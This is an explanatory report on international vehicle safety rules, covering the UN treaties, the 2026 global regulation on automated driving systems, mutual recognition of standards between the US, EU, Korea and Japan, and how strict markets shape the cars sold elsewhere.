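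Governments may also keep stricter rules of their own, and a GTR can include a less strict level for developing countries. These allowances make it easier for governments to agree, which helps to explain how a treaty that needs consensus has produced more than 20 GTRs. Low attendance also helps, since absent countries cannot object. UNECE's *1998 Agreement* (2018) records representatives of only 12 of the 36 parties at a voting session in June 2018. The European Union and its member states count as one party for the quorum, so 11 would have been enough.

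The members knew that the treaty was not working as well as it should, so in 2016 they adopted a special resolution on how to improve it, UNECE's *Proposal for new Special Resolution No. 2 (S.R.2)* (2016). Pedestrian protection is an example of what had gone wrong.

### Sixteen years to a proposal on pedestrians

The forum established GTR 9, a regulation on pedestrian safety, in November 2008, and the United States voted for it. The regulation's head and leg tests resemble the European tests that carmakers had promised in 2001 to pass. The American vote obliged NHTSA to start work on a rule. NHTSA published a proposal in September 2024, nearly sixteen years later, after fifteen yearly progress reports had fallen due. The proposal covered only the head tests, and carmakers do not have to follow it unless NHTSA issues a final rule.

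Countries in the 1958 Agreement moved much faster. By 2012 they had turned GTR 9 into UN Regulation 127, so that an approval in one country counted in the others. The European Union already had a law with similar tests. The countries have kept revising both GTR 9 and Regulation 127. The June 2026 agenda included an amendment to GTR 9 on how laboratories certify one of the dummy legs, and an amendment to Regulation 127 that would add GTR 9's newer requirements for pop-up bonnets.

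American pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. The missing rule can explain only a small part of this increase, because NHTSA estimated that its proposal would save about 67 lives a year. The delay still led to preventable deaths, but it did not break the treaty.

GTR 8, on stability control, had a much easier start because the United States had already issued its own rule and the forum copied it. The pedestrian protection rule came from Europe and Japan, and it would have required changes to the tall fronts of American pickups to protect pedestrians rather than the trucks' buyers. The 1998 Agreement did very little to make NHTSA act, but it gave the agency a tested text to work from once it decided to act, which should spare carmakers a third set of crash tests.

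### Why driverless cars needed a different kind of rule

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver. Regulators can test a seat belt by pulling on it and automatic braking with a few dozen runs at a target, but tests like these aren't enough for a system that has to handle almost anything that happens on a road. A company that knew the test runs in advance could also design for those alone.

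Counting crashes on the road doesn't solve the problem either, at least before the cars go on sale. If the true death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death is roughly e^(−rm). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below r, a company needs this chance to be no more than 5 percent, which gives m ≈ 3/r. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so a company would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than eleven years. The software would change many times in that period, and after each change it might be unclear whether the earlier miles still counted.

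Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as central to the forum's rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. The company has to work out what could go wrong and show why the remaining risk is acceptable, and an assessor then checks the argument for weaknesses.

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in one city has to claim mainly that the cars pose no unreasonable risk there. This rests on narrower claims, for example that the cars can detect a pedestrian in dark clothing at night and stop safely if a sensor fails. For the pedestrian claim, the company might offer simulations, track tests with dummies and records from supervised driving. It must also state its assumptions, such as that the cars will never drive in snow. An assessor may accept that the cars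 detect pedestrians but notice that all the track tests were on dry roads.

Other industries have used this method for decades. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The method suits new technology because the regulator does not need to know in advance which tests matter. But it relies heavily on the judgement and honesty of the people involved. After a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, the official inquiry found that its safety case had been done badly, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe.

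### What the makers of driverless cars must do

In March 2026 Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (session report in UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The requirements cover the company as well as the car, and they continue to apply once the car is on the road.

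The company first needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for controlling risk from the first design until the last car leaves service. These might specify who can stop a software release or how a test driver's complaint reaches the engineers. Auditors check the system and can find that a company would be slow to notice if its cars drove badly, though an audit cannot show that a car drives well.

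The company then has to test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the tests are credible. This matters most for simulation, where most of the testing happens. Suppose a simulated car braking from 50 km/h on a wet road stops in 20 metres, but the real car needs 25. A pedestrian 20 metres ahead is safe in the simulation, but the real car would hit them at about 22 km/h. Thousands of simulated near misses could be collisions on a real road. A late amendment, summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), therefore requires companies to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits.

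The safety case brings this evidence together. It must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", the wording reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. That is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. But it has no numerical threshold, so two assessors could disagree about whether a careful driver would have seen a child step out from behind a van.

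Once the cars are in use, the company must monitor how they perform and report to the authorities, partly because only a large fleet can drive enough miles to reveal rare failures. The cars must also record safety-relevant data. An amendment from May 2026, also listed by UNECE, set the recording period for images to run from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Investigators could then review the images from the car's cameras, whereas they rarely have a record of what a human driver saw.

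### Two votes on one set of requirements

Canada's representative traced the work back about ten years to early groups on automated driving and automatic steering. GRVA approved the drafts in January 2026. NHTSA (2026) then asked Americans to comment on the draft GTR to help settle the government's position and how the GTR might relate to future American rules. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the state officials who register vehicles and license drivers, supported the draft's emphasis on performance over detailed design rules. The working party finished the text in May.

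UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the forum's two votes on 24 June. The committee for the 1958 Agreement adopted a new UN Regulation, and the committee for the 1998 Agreement established a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) with the same core requirements. The UN Regulation is number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom as supporters. The 1958 Agreement committee also adopted 92 amendments to older regulations, so that authorities can apply those regulations to cars without a steering wheel or pedals.

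The drafters made one text work for both legal systems by separating what a company must show from who checks it. An earlier version of the GTR referred to an approval authority, which the United States does not have for vehicle safety. Amendments in May and June replaced this with the neutral word "assessment", while the UN Regulation keeps its approval authorities. The carmakers' international association, OICA, welcomed the result as a bridge between the two treaties.

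Timing also helped, because few countries had detailed national rules for driverless cars yet and governments had less to undo than with crash tests. Manufacturers wanted to avoid another split in the rules. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers feared other countries would block vehicles developed for one market. American and Chinese companies both hope to export driverless cars, so both could gain from a shared text even while competing.

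### When the rules take effect, and where

Under the 1958 Agreement, members have six months to object after the Secretary-General notifies them of a new regulation. Regulation 185 therefore cannot take effect before the last week of December 2026, and January 2027 is more likely. More than one-fifth of the members would have to object to stop it, which is improbable with the European Union and Japan in favour. The GTR entered its own treaty's registry on the day of the vote, but it binds no carmaker until a country puts it into national law. UN News reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which does not match either treaty's procedure.

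Countries that apply Regulation 185 must accept each other's approvals of driverless cars. The European Union must also publish the regulation in its official journal. Governments still control their own traffic laws, including where a car may drive without anyone at the wheel, so an approved car may be legal to sell in a country but not allowed to drive itself anywhere there. OICA asked for more shared rules on this too.

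Mutual recognition is harder to justify for a safety case than for a headlamp. In January Switzerland's representative asked whether authorities that only receive an approval would also need the competence that the regulation demands. The British representative answered that only the authority granting the approval would need it, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). A country without experts in machine learning can therefore let in driverless cars based on another country's judgement. This saves small countries a lot of work, but it also lets a company look for the most easily persuaded authority. The treaty's remedy for a bad approval starts only after somebody has found the fault.

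China is writing a national regulation based on the draft GTR. Its representative said in January that the regulation would contain additional and more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese system. Foreign companies will therefore have to meet those provisions too, and Chinese permission to sell a car will not allow its sale in any other market. A Chinese carmaker can still apply for a UN approval from an authority in Europe, just as a German one can.

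The United States is the furthest from adopting the GTR. Having supported it, the country must put the text through American rule-making or explain why not, and if it has not decided by June 2027, a first progress report is due by late August. NHTSA will also face a legal difficulty it did not have with GTR 9, because a requirement to present a convincing argument does not fit well with the rule that each FMVSS must be objective. The agency could turn parts of the GTR into reporting duties or use it as guidance, but a standard that simply copied the safety case would probably be challenged in court. American companies can already run driverless taxis wherever state law allows and the cars meet the existing FMVSS, so they do not need the GTR to operate at home.

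### Whether governments compromised on safety

No government had to weaken an existing rule to reach agreement in June. The 1998 Agreement bars work under it from lowering safety in any member country, and China's plan for extra provisions shows that members can demand more. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy there, praised the regulation for favouring no particular technology or use. On this view, the forum reached agreement without settling for the lowest standard that anyone would accept.

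The forum mostly left the most divisive questions for later. The text sets few pass marks, so countries had few to reject as too low. The rules do not specify how much evidence is enough, and under the 1998 Agreement they do not say who must judge it or when a country must start applying them. Governments can therefore agree to the text and still apply quite different standards. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs and motor sport, supported the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they should not count as "definitive validation of this technology".

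The forum's work since June supports the FIA's caution. In October the European Commission proposed amendments for a second phase, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. They would require an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet and make audits of safety management more consistent between countries. Thousands of cars running the same software can all fail at once, which human drivers do not do, and countries have less reason to accept each other's approvals when their audits differ. Another list of unresolved issues includes how assessors should test whether a safety case is suitable.

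In May the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals among the other road users that a driverless car must consider. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the working party put off a decision.

The forum is trying to narrow the differences in judgement with a guidance document on interpreting the requirements. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Netherlands has been coordinating the work and that GRVA reviewed a revised version in September 2026. Such guidance can partly do for safety cases what a test procedure does for crash tests, because it gives assessors in different countries the same questions to ask. It will take several real approvals, and probably a dispute over one of them, to show whether assessors also reach the same conclusions.

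## When one country accepts another's safety standards

Members of the 1958 Agreement accept each other's approvals because they have first agreed on what a car must do. The United States has no such agreement with Europe, Japan or South Korea, so its trade negotiators have asked those governments to admit cars that meet American rules instead of local ones. Korea and Japan have agreed, within limits. The European Union said in August 2025 that it intended to do something similar, which would require new European legislation.

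### What a government can agree to recognise

A government gives up the least control when it accepts another country's test results but not its approvals. This works only where both countries require the same test. If Europe and the United States required the same side-impact test, a German authority could take measurements from a laboratory in Michigan, check them against the European limits and decide for itself whether to approve the car. The company would avoid paying for a second crash test, and neither standard would change.

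Members of the 1958 Agreement go further and recognise each other's approvals, so the importing country no longer judges the test results itself. But the car still has to meet a rule that the importing country applies.

Under equivalence, a government accepts a different foreign rule as good enough. This can be harmless, since two countries' tests may pull on seat belt anchorages with slightly different forces and still result in equally strong anchorages. But if the foreign rule is weaker, or does not exist, cars with less protection than the domestic rule requires become legal.

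Suppose two countries set the same requirement at levels a and b. A company that sells one design in both countries must currently meet the higher level, max(a, b). Under equivalence, it needs to meet only the lower level, min(a, b).

Safety also depends on whether governments recognise each other's rules as a complete set or one at a time. Suppose one country requires a soft bonnet to protect pedestrians but has no rule on roof strength, and the other requires a strong roof but has no rule on bonnets. If each accepts the other's complete set, every car still has at least one of the two protections. If they accept each other's rules one at a time, and treat having no rule as equivalent to having one, a company could sell a car with neither protection, which both countries previously banned. Negotiators can avoid this by comparing the rules in pairs and excluding any pair that protects people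 unequally, but that takes years of technical work.

Recognising American standards as equivalent would also remove the check before sale, because American makers certify their own cars. A government that recognises a standard lets in every company that meets it, unless it adds a condition about where the car was built. For example, Mexico accepts cars certified to UN regulations, and Chinese brands, which mostly use that route, now account for about 20 percent of its new car sales, according to Noble in *Here's what reciprocal recognition of U.S., EU vehicle regulations could mean*.

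### Where the European and American rules differ

*Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), lists requirements that Europe has and the United States lacks. ETSC is an advocacy group for stricter vehicle rules, and it notes that the list is not a full comparison, since it omits American rules that Europe lacks and areas where the two sets of rules conflict, such as lighting. The table gives the main requirements on the list and the dates from which they apply to all new vehicles.

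| Requirement | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian protection (head and leg tests) | Phased in, starting with new types in 2005 | None; NHTSA proposed a rule in 2024 |
| Automatic braking for other vehicles (cars and vans) | July 2024 | September 2029, with stricter tests |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists | July 2026 | Pedestrians only, September 2029 |
| Emergency lane keeping | July 2024 | None |
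| Intelligent speed assistance, which alerts a driver who exceeds the limit | July 2024 | None |
| Drowsiness warning | July 2024 | None |
| Distraction warning | July 2026 | None |
| Rear seat belt reminders | September 2021 | September 2027 |
| Automatic emergency call after a crash | March 2018 | None |
| Limits on driver-assistance systems, if the maker fits them | UN Regulations 79 and 171 | None |
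| Side guards on lorries | 1991 | None |
| Blind-spot detection on lorries and buses | July 2024 | None |

Much of the gap concerns people outside the car, and most of the rest concerns electronics that warn or correct the driver. The United States is most clearly stricter on automatic braking, although NHTSA has proposed delaying that rule until 2031.

American law also has crash requirements that ETSC's list omits by design. Europe has no equivalent of the unbelted-dummy test and no roof-strength test for ordinary cars. Mitch Zajac, a trade lawyer Noble interviewed, argued that American crashworthiness standards are tougher than Europe's. Canada's transport ministry, whose rules largely follow the American ones, also told Noble that some European crash tests are less demanding than its own.

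American and European cars differ less than the laws that govern them. Most new American cars already have automatic braking, and many models sell on both continents with similar equipment. Equivalence would matter most for vehicles designed only for American buyers, such as full-size pickups, because their makers have had no reason to make them meet European pedestrian safety rules.

### The transatlantic talks of 2013 to 2016

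Carmakers have long wanted equivalence, because designing and testing one model for two sets of rules can add millions of dollars to its cost. Their best chance was the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a broad trade agreement that the United States and the European Union began negotiating in 2013. The Congressional Research Service (2014), which advises the US Congress, examined how TTIP might bring the two sets of vehicle rules closer together. It noted that several agencies would be involved, and that the industry supported the talks partly because greenhouse gas rules differed.

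The negotiators started with individual rules. The European Commission published one test case on seat belt anchorages and another on lighting and mirrors. According to ETSC's *Briefing* on the talks, some of the rules could count as equivalent and others could not. ETSC complained that the Commission released both papers only after American officials had discussed them, and that neither covered protection in a crash. In April 2016 officials were still going through the safety rules area by area, using three test cases, according to minutes quoted in CLEPA's *TTIP targets automotive safety standard harmonisation*.

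The car industry had meanwhile paid for a study of whether cars built to EU and US rules protect people equally well. Researchers from Michigan, Sweden, France and Britain published it as a report in 2015 and as a journal article in 2018. *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2018) explains why they could not simply compare injury rates. Americans and Europeans have different kinds of crashes, so a difference in injuries might come from the roads rather than the cars.

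The researchers built two statistical models, one from American crashes and one from European crashes. Each model estimates a front-seat occupant's risk of serious or fatal injury from details such as the severity of the impact, the person's age and whether they wore a belt. The researchers then applied both models to one set of American crashes and one set of European crashes to estimate how each region's cars would have done in the other's crashes.

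| Type of crash | Set of crashes | Risk in European cars | Risk in American cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side | American | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Front and side | European | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Rollover | American | 12.8% | 7.1% |
| Rollover | European | 10.3% | 6.7% |

European cars probably did better in front and side crashes, and American cars in rollovers, but the uncertainty is large. For front and side crashes in America, the 95 percent interval runs from 5.1 percentage points in favour of European cars to 2.7 points in favour of American ones. If the estimates are normally distributed, as the researchers assumed, there is roughly a 73 percent chance that European cars are safer in those crashes, and an 82 percent chance that American cars are safer in American rollovers.

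Flannagan and colleagues avoided tests of statistical significance because failing to find a difference does not show that none exists. Such a test would have found no significant difference in any of the four rows, and a careless negotiator could have presented that as proof of equivalence. The researchers instead estimated the probability that the two risks were within two percentage points of each other. It was 59 percent for front and side crashes in America, 39 percent for those in Europe, and 17 and 25 percent for rollovers. They chose the two-point margin only as an illustration and left governments to set the real one. Two points is generous, since it is more than half of the 3.5 percent risk in American cars.

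ETSC has often quoted the study as showing that European cars are 33 percent safer in front and side crashes, but that figure is for American roads. The published estimates for European roads, which matter more for cars entering Europe, imply a 20 percent reduction. The results may also reflect crash-test ratings or buyers' choices as much as the law. The injury models cover only people inside the car, so they don't test the largest gap between the two sets of rules. The original report, also called *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (2015), did look at equipment for avoiding crashes, and its results favoured European mirrors and American headlamps.

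The study did not give the industry the result it needed. One researcher warned that immediately recognizing American vehicles could lead to more deaths or serious injuries in Europe, The Independent reported. ETSC called for car safety to be left out of the negotiations until there was more research. The European carmakers' association was still confident that the rules could converge without any loss of safety, according to Techdirt's *Auto Industry's Own Study Demolishes Case For Car Safety Harmonization In TAFTA/TTIP* (2015).

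The talks stopped after the American election of November 2016, without an agreement on cars or anything else. They had run into opposition over food standards and special courts for investors, so the crash study did not end them. But two governments and an industry that all wanted a deal had worked for three years without producing a case for treating the crash rules as equal.

### Korea and Japan make exceptions for American-made cars

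South Korea had already accepted American standards as equivalent for a limited number of cars. Under its free trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2012, an American-made car that meets the FMVSS counts as meeting Korean safety standards. The limit was originally 25,000 cars a year for each manufacturer, and the two governments later raised it to 50,000. In November 2025, Korea promised to remove the limit as part of a deal to lower American tariffs.

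A cap limits the harm that a weak foreign rule can do, because only a set number of cars can enter under it. It also makes the concession easier to defend at home. Korea's cap has probably restrained few companies. Tesla, the most successful American brand in Korea, has about 239,000 cars registered there, but all except some 55,000 are Model 3s and Model Ys made in China. Those 55,000 cars, which accumulated over many years, equal about one year's allowance.

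Japan followed on 16 February 2026, to carry out a tariff deal it had made with the United States the previous July. Certain American-made passenger cars certified under the American procedure can now be sold in Japan without further tests there, according to MLex's *Japan creates fast-track approval for US-made cars under tariff pact* (2026). The transport minister still has to certify each model. The cars must carry a mark on the rear and a note in their inspection certificate, which should at least let researchers compare their crash record with that of other cars.

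Japanese companies were among the first to use the scheme. Toyota (2026) began selling its Texas-built Tundra pickup and Indiana-built Highlander SUV in Japan in April, and Honda (2026) announced two American-built models for the second half of the year. Toyota planned to sell 80 Tundras and 40 Highlanders a month in Japan, where people buy more than four million new vehicles a year. The company presented the imports partly as a way to strengthen relations with the United States.

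The effect on Japanese road safety will be tiny at these volumes. But the Tundra is nearly six metres long, and Japan now admits it without checking it against the international pedestrian protection rule that Japan helped write. Tariffs led to this change in about seven months, whereas it took sixteen years under the 1998 Agreement to get an American proposal on pedestrian protection.

### The European statement of August 2025

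On 21 August 2025 the European Union and the United States published the terms of a tariff deal. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) contains one sentence about car standards: the two sides "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards". It sets no deadline and does not explain how recognition would work. The American tariff cut for European cars, from 27.5 to 15 percent, depended on the EU proposing a law to lower its own tariffs, not on any change to vehicle rules.

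Three months earlier the Commission had ruled out something very similar. Road safety, consumer and cycling groups had written to its president in March to ask her not to offer equivalence. Rubinacci (2025), a senior trade official, replied on her behalf that European safety and environmental standards were not "up for negotiation", and that the Commission would discuss only simpler procedures, such as partly accepting test results where the requirements were identical. In *European Commission reneges on road safety promises* (2025), the European Cyclists' Federation, which had signed the letter, called the August sentence a complete reversal.

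On the day of the announcement, ETSC (2025) objected that the Union had "waved the white flag on road safety". In October about 80 organisations and cities, including Euro NCAP, Paris and Amsterdam, asked European governments to oppose the plan. Their letter, ETSC's *The intention to accept lower US vehicle standards risks increasing deaths* (2025), lists the requirements that American rules lack. It also raises a concern about jobs, because BMW, Mercedes and Stellantis already build many cars in the United States and could move more production there, then ship the cars back under the weaker rules. Toyota and Honda have since shipped American-built cars back to Japan under American rules on a small scale.

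Some of the campaigners' evidence is weaker than their list of missing rules. The October letter says European regulations helped reduce road deaths by 36 percent since 2010, while American deaths rose by 30 percent. Two months earlier, the cyclists' federation had put the European fall since 2010 at 21 percent. Speed, alcohol, road design and how much people drive also affect the number of deaths, so these figures cannot show how many the vehicle rules prevented. The letter also recommends the 1998 Agreement as an "effective and reliable" way to reach common standards, a description that is hard to reconcile with the agreement's record on pedestrians.

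In *Unfair competition?*, ETSC's communications director, Dudley Curtis, made a stronger argument to Lory. He said every company building cars in Europe would complain if American rivals could follow easier rules in the same market, and that this would put "enormous pressure" on the Union to lower its own standards. A small number of imports could then weaken protection on millions of European cars. Nothing like what he predicted has yet happened in Korea, but manufacturers often make this kind of complaint.

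The American industry wants full equivalence. Matt Blunt, who leads the lobby group for General Motors, Ford and Stellantis, told Noble that the deal would be meaningful only if Europe fully accepted the FMVSS and American certification. The Commission has described something narrower. Argus Media's *EU holds line on car CO2 goals ahead of US talks* (2025) reports that, days after the statement, officials expected to discuss how companies test and certify cars, and that any change to the standards would require amending European law.

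The tariff part of the deal has moved ahead without the part on standards. On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to two laws that carry out the tariff commitments, the main one by 440 votes to 151. The tariff preferences run until the end of 2029 unless the Union renews them (European Parliament, *EU-US trade*, 2026). Accepting American car standards would require separate legislation, which would go to many of the politicians the campaigners have been writing to.

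### Pickups that already get in

Some American vehicles reach European roads without meeting the normal rules. Individual Vehicle Approval lets a national authority approve a single unusual vehicle, such as a custom-built car, under national requirements instead of full type approval. Importers have used it for large pickups such as the Ram 1500 and Ford F-150. Transport & Environment's *The car industry's interests are not always Europe's interests* reports that nearly 5,200 Rams were sold this way in 2024. That is only about one in every 2,000 new cars in the EU, but a lot for a procedure meant for one-off vehicles.

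The Commission drafted a reform that would make these vehicles meet European rules on pedestrian protection, carbon dioxide and on-road exhaust tests. WardsAuto reports that Blunt's group wrote to the American trade team in December 2025, asking it to stop the change. The group argued that the draft contradicted the August statement because it no longer mentioned the American safety standards. A Commission spokesperson replied that the reform did not affect the statement, and that any future agreement on standards would apply to both ordinary and individual approvals.

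Lucien Mathieu of Transport & Environment pointed out to WardsAuto that two somewhat smaller pickups, the Toyota Hilux and Ford Ranger, already meet the European rules. The dispute is therefore about whether the makers of the largest American models must either pay to redesign them or give up a few thousand sales.

According to *EU rules on pick-up trucks draw US automaker pushback* (Vimal, 2026), the American ambassador to the Union, Andrew Puzder, took up the companies' complaint in April 2026, and by then the reform was not expected until 2027. Germany, which grants most of these approvals, has also drafted a revision of its own rules with a limit on numbers. The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe considers the limit too high and says in *Monster-Pick-Ups aus USA* that the draft would not ensure that the vehicles meet safety standards. The joint statement has not changed any European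 vehicle rules, but American companies can now cite it to argue against tightening them.

### Tesla's driving software in Korea

Korea is an example of how equivalence can affect software. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes while a driver watches and remains responsible for any accident. Korean safety standards require the driver to intervene directly when the car changes lanes, and the land ministry maintains that the software does not comply.

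Owners of American-made Teslas can use the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in South Korea because the country's trade agreement with the United States treats a car that meets American rules as meeting Korean ones. *Tesla Korea's 'unverified' FSD under scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 45,000 such cars were on Korean roads in October 2026. No Korean authority had tested the software. Tesla's country manager, Seo Young-deuk, told the National Assembly that the company had never asked for a test but would take part if the government set up a procedure.

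The ministry said it could not block the software on American-made cars because no international standard governs it, though UN Regulation 171 covers driver-assistance systems of this general kind and the European Union applies it. The more important gap is in American law, which has no FMVSS for such systems. An American certificate therefore covers the car's belts, brakes and lights, but not how well the software drives. By accepting the certificate for the whole car, Korea also gave up its own rule on lane changes, with no American rule to replace it.

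About 184,000 of the 239,000 Teslas registered in Korea are Model 3s and Model Ys made in Shanghai. The trade agreement does not cover these cars, and they need special approval to use the software. Tesla applied for it on 22 October by emailing a five-page document to the Korea Transportation Safety Authority. Two pages described the software using information already on the company's website, and the other three were cover pages from a Dutch approval.

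*Korean authority rejects request for full self-driving for China-made Teslas* (Nam, 2026) reports that the authority rejected the application on 20 November, having received no detailed technical evidence or safety data. The ministry added that it had repeatedly asked Tesla for proof of safety and details of American defect investigations, but had received no specific answers.

The authority never got far enough to judge the software, so its refusal doesn't show that the software is dangerous. The software's use on 45,000 cars doesn't show that it is safe either. The two groups of cars differed in where Tesla built them, which determined whether the company had to provide evidence but is no guide to the risk to a pedestrian in Seoul. Tesla had little reason to prepare a thorough file for a country where it could already offer the feature on some of its cars, although a successful application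 would have given it access to four times as many.

Software also weakens the limits that make it tolerable to accept another country's standards for hardware. An import cap counts cars as they enter the country, but a company can send new driving functions to cars that arrived years earlier. A government that judged American rules adequate for the cars of 2012 may also have accepted products that nobody had designed then. Korea accepts the American maker's declaration that a car meets those rules, but it has had to ask Tesla for information about the American investigations that are supposed to check such declarations.

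Europe has handled the Dutch approval differently. In April 2026, ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned that a committee in Brussels could soon allow hands-off driving across the EU based on one national approval. ETSC objected that the committee meets in private. Even so, an authority had examined the system under European law, and other governments could question its decision before the approval spread, which Korean officials could not do with the American-made cars.

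Korea could have kept more control with a narrower clause in the trade agreement. It could have accepted American certificates only on subjects that an FMVSS covers, and kept its own rules for everything else. It could also have required companies to give Korean officials the same safety data they give NHTSA, and to seek a new decision when an update adds an ability the car lacked when it was imported. American-made Teslas would then have needed the same special approval for their driving software as the cars from Shanghai.

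## How strict markets change the cars sold elsewhere

Korea and Japan changed their rules because the United States asked them to. Strict rules can also spread without agreement between governments. A carmaker that redesigns a car for a demanding market may find it cheaper to sell the same car everywhere, and may then want other governments to adopt the rule so that its competitors have to meet it too. Economists and political scientists have found evidence of both effects, mostly for fuel economy and exhaust emissions. But carmakers have often removed safety equipment from cars sold in countries that did not require it.

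### The California and Brussels effects

The political scientist David Vogel described the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set stricter exhaust limits than other American states, and carmakers met them because the market was too large to give up. Once they had learned to build cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist similar limits elsewhere, and other states tightened their own. Vogel was challenging the more familiar idea of a Delaware effect, in which states compete for business by relaxing their rules, as Delaware did to attract company registrations.

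Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, give four conditions that make the California effect more likely:

- The rule concerns the product and not the way a factory makes it. Customs officials can turn away a car with a dirty exhaust, but a car built by workers without sick pay looks like any other.
- The strict market is large compared with the exporter's home market.
- Meeting the rule costs little compared with the value of selling there.
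- The exporter's main foreign market is much stricter than its home market.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied the idea to the European Union and called it the Brussels effect. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) also requires a large market, but adds three conditions. The government must want strict rules, have officials who can enforce them and shut out companies that break them, and regulate something that cannot easily move elsewhere. Carmakers cannot move their European buyers to another country the way banks can move their trading to avoid a tax.

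These four conditions explain why foreign companies obey European rules in Europe. Bradford's fifth condition, non-divisibility, explains why those companies might follow the same rules elsewhere. It applies when a company cannot keep different standards in different markets, or would lose money by doing so.

Bradford distinguishes two forms of the Brussels effect. In the de facto form, companies follow a European rule worldwide even though other countries' laws stay the same. In the de jure form, other governments write the rule into their own law, sometimes because companies that already comply lobby for it. The de jure form protects car buyers more reliably, because a carmaker can drop a feature that no law requires.

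Cars meet these conditions only in part. Bradford reports that a European directive on recycling old cars and limiting the toxic metals in them affected Korean and Japanese carmakers, but had little effect on American companies, which sold almost no cars in Europe. She also notes that carmakers use different technologies to meet different countries' emission rules. A 2013 Scholars Strategy Network brief based on Vogel's later work claims that multinational firms now adopt European standards for all the products they market globally. That claim is too strong for the car industry, because some American pickups do not meet European pedestrian rules.

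### One design or two

Suppose a carmaker sells the same model in a strict market that requires a safety feature and in a laxer market that does not. It can fit the feature to every car or keep a second design without it. Let F be the fixed cost of keeping the second design, including the extra engineering, testing, factory tools and stocks of parts. Let c be the cost of the feature per car, and N the number of cars the company sells in the laxer market. Fitting the feature everywhere is cheaper when

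F > c × N.

The table uses invented numbers, with a fixed cost of $50 million and a feature that costs $200 per car.

| Cars sold in the laxer market | Cost of fitting the feature there | Cost of a second design | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $20 million | $50 million | One design |
| 250,000 | $50 million | $50 million | No difference |
| 500,000 | $100 million | $50 million | Two designs |

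A strict country therefore has the most influence over cars sold in small markets. A large lax market can support its own design, which is one reason Vogel and Kagan's second condition is about the size of the strict market relative to the lax one.

Cheaper features spread further. NHTSA estimated that stability control cost $111 per car if anti-lock brakes were already fitted and $479 if they weren't. With the same invented fixed cost of $50 million, a company whose cars already had anti-lock brakes would fit stability control everywhere if it sold fewer than about 450,000 cars in the laxer market. Without anti-lock brakes, that limit would fall to about 104,000. Anti-lock brakes thus made it easier for stability control to spread, even to countries that required neither.

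Buyers in the laxer market may also pay more for a car with the feature. If they will pay v more, the condition becomes F > (c − v) × N. In the example with 500,000 cars, if buyers value the $200 feature at $120, the net cost of fitting it falls from $100 million to $40 million, and one design becomes cheaper than two. If they value it at $200 or more, the company has a reason to fit it without any foreign rule. For a soft bonnet that protects pedestrians, v is probably close to zero.

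The formula assumes that the stricter design is legal in both markets, which is not always true. Where American and European headlamp rules conflict, a company has to make two headlamps whatever they cost. But one design can often satisfy both governments if they regulate different things. Bradford points out that companies may then end up meeting a stricter combination of standards than either government required. For example, a car could have a roof strong enough for American law and a bonnet soft enough for European law.

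### Why carmakers leave equipment out

Volkswagen left the airbags out of its basic Indian Polo but evidently kept a good body structure, which the formula may explain. A weaker body needs its own tools and crash tests, so F is high, and thinner steel may save little per car. Leaving out an airbag takes much less engineering. If, hypothetically, a version without airbags costs $2 million to prepare and saves $100 per car, it pays for itself after 20,000 cars.

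The car's zero-star rating made the cheaper version harder to sell, so it changed v rather than F or c. Volkswagen dropped that version before Indian law required airbags.

Nissan's Tsuru, the Mexican car that collapsed when it hit the American Versa, was a 1992 design still in production, not a modern design with features removed. Nissan had probably paid for the tools long before, so keeping the Tsuru alongside its newer designs cost very little. Replacing it would have required new investment and a higher price. An old model can therefore survive in a lax market for decades, even if its maker would never design such a car today.

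Buyers in rich countries can get less equipment too, as Australians did when Toyota and Ford left stability control off the Yaris and Focus sold there. A company may also leave a feature off the basic car so that it can sell it as an expensive option, even when fitting it everywhere would be cheap.

### What a Japanese subsidy did to American cars

*Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) offers some of the best evidence that a policy in one country can change the cars sold in another. In 2009 Japan began paying buyers roughly $700 to $1,500 if they chose a car that beat a fuel economy target for its weight. Each model had to qualify on its own, so a company could not offset an inefficient model by selling an efficient one.

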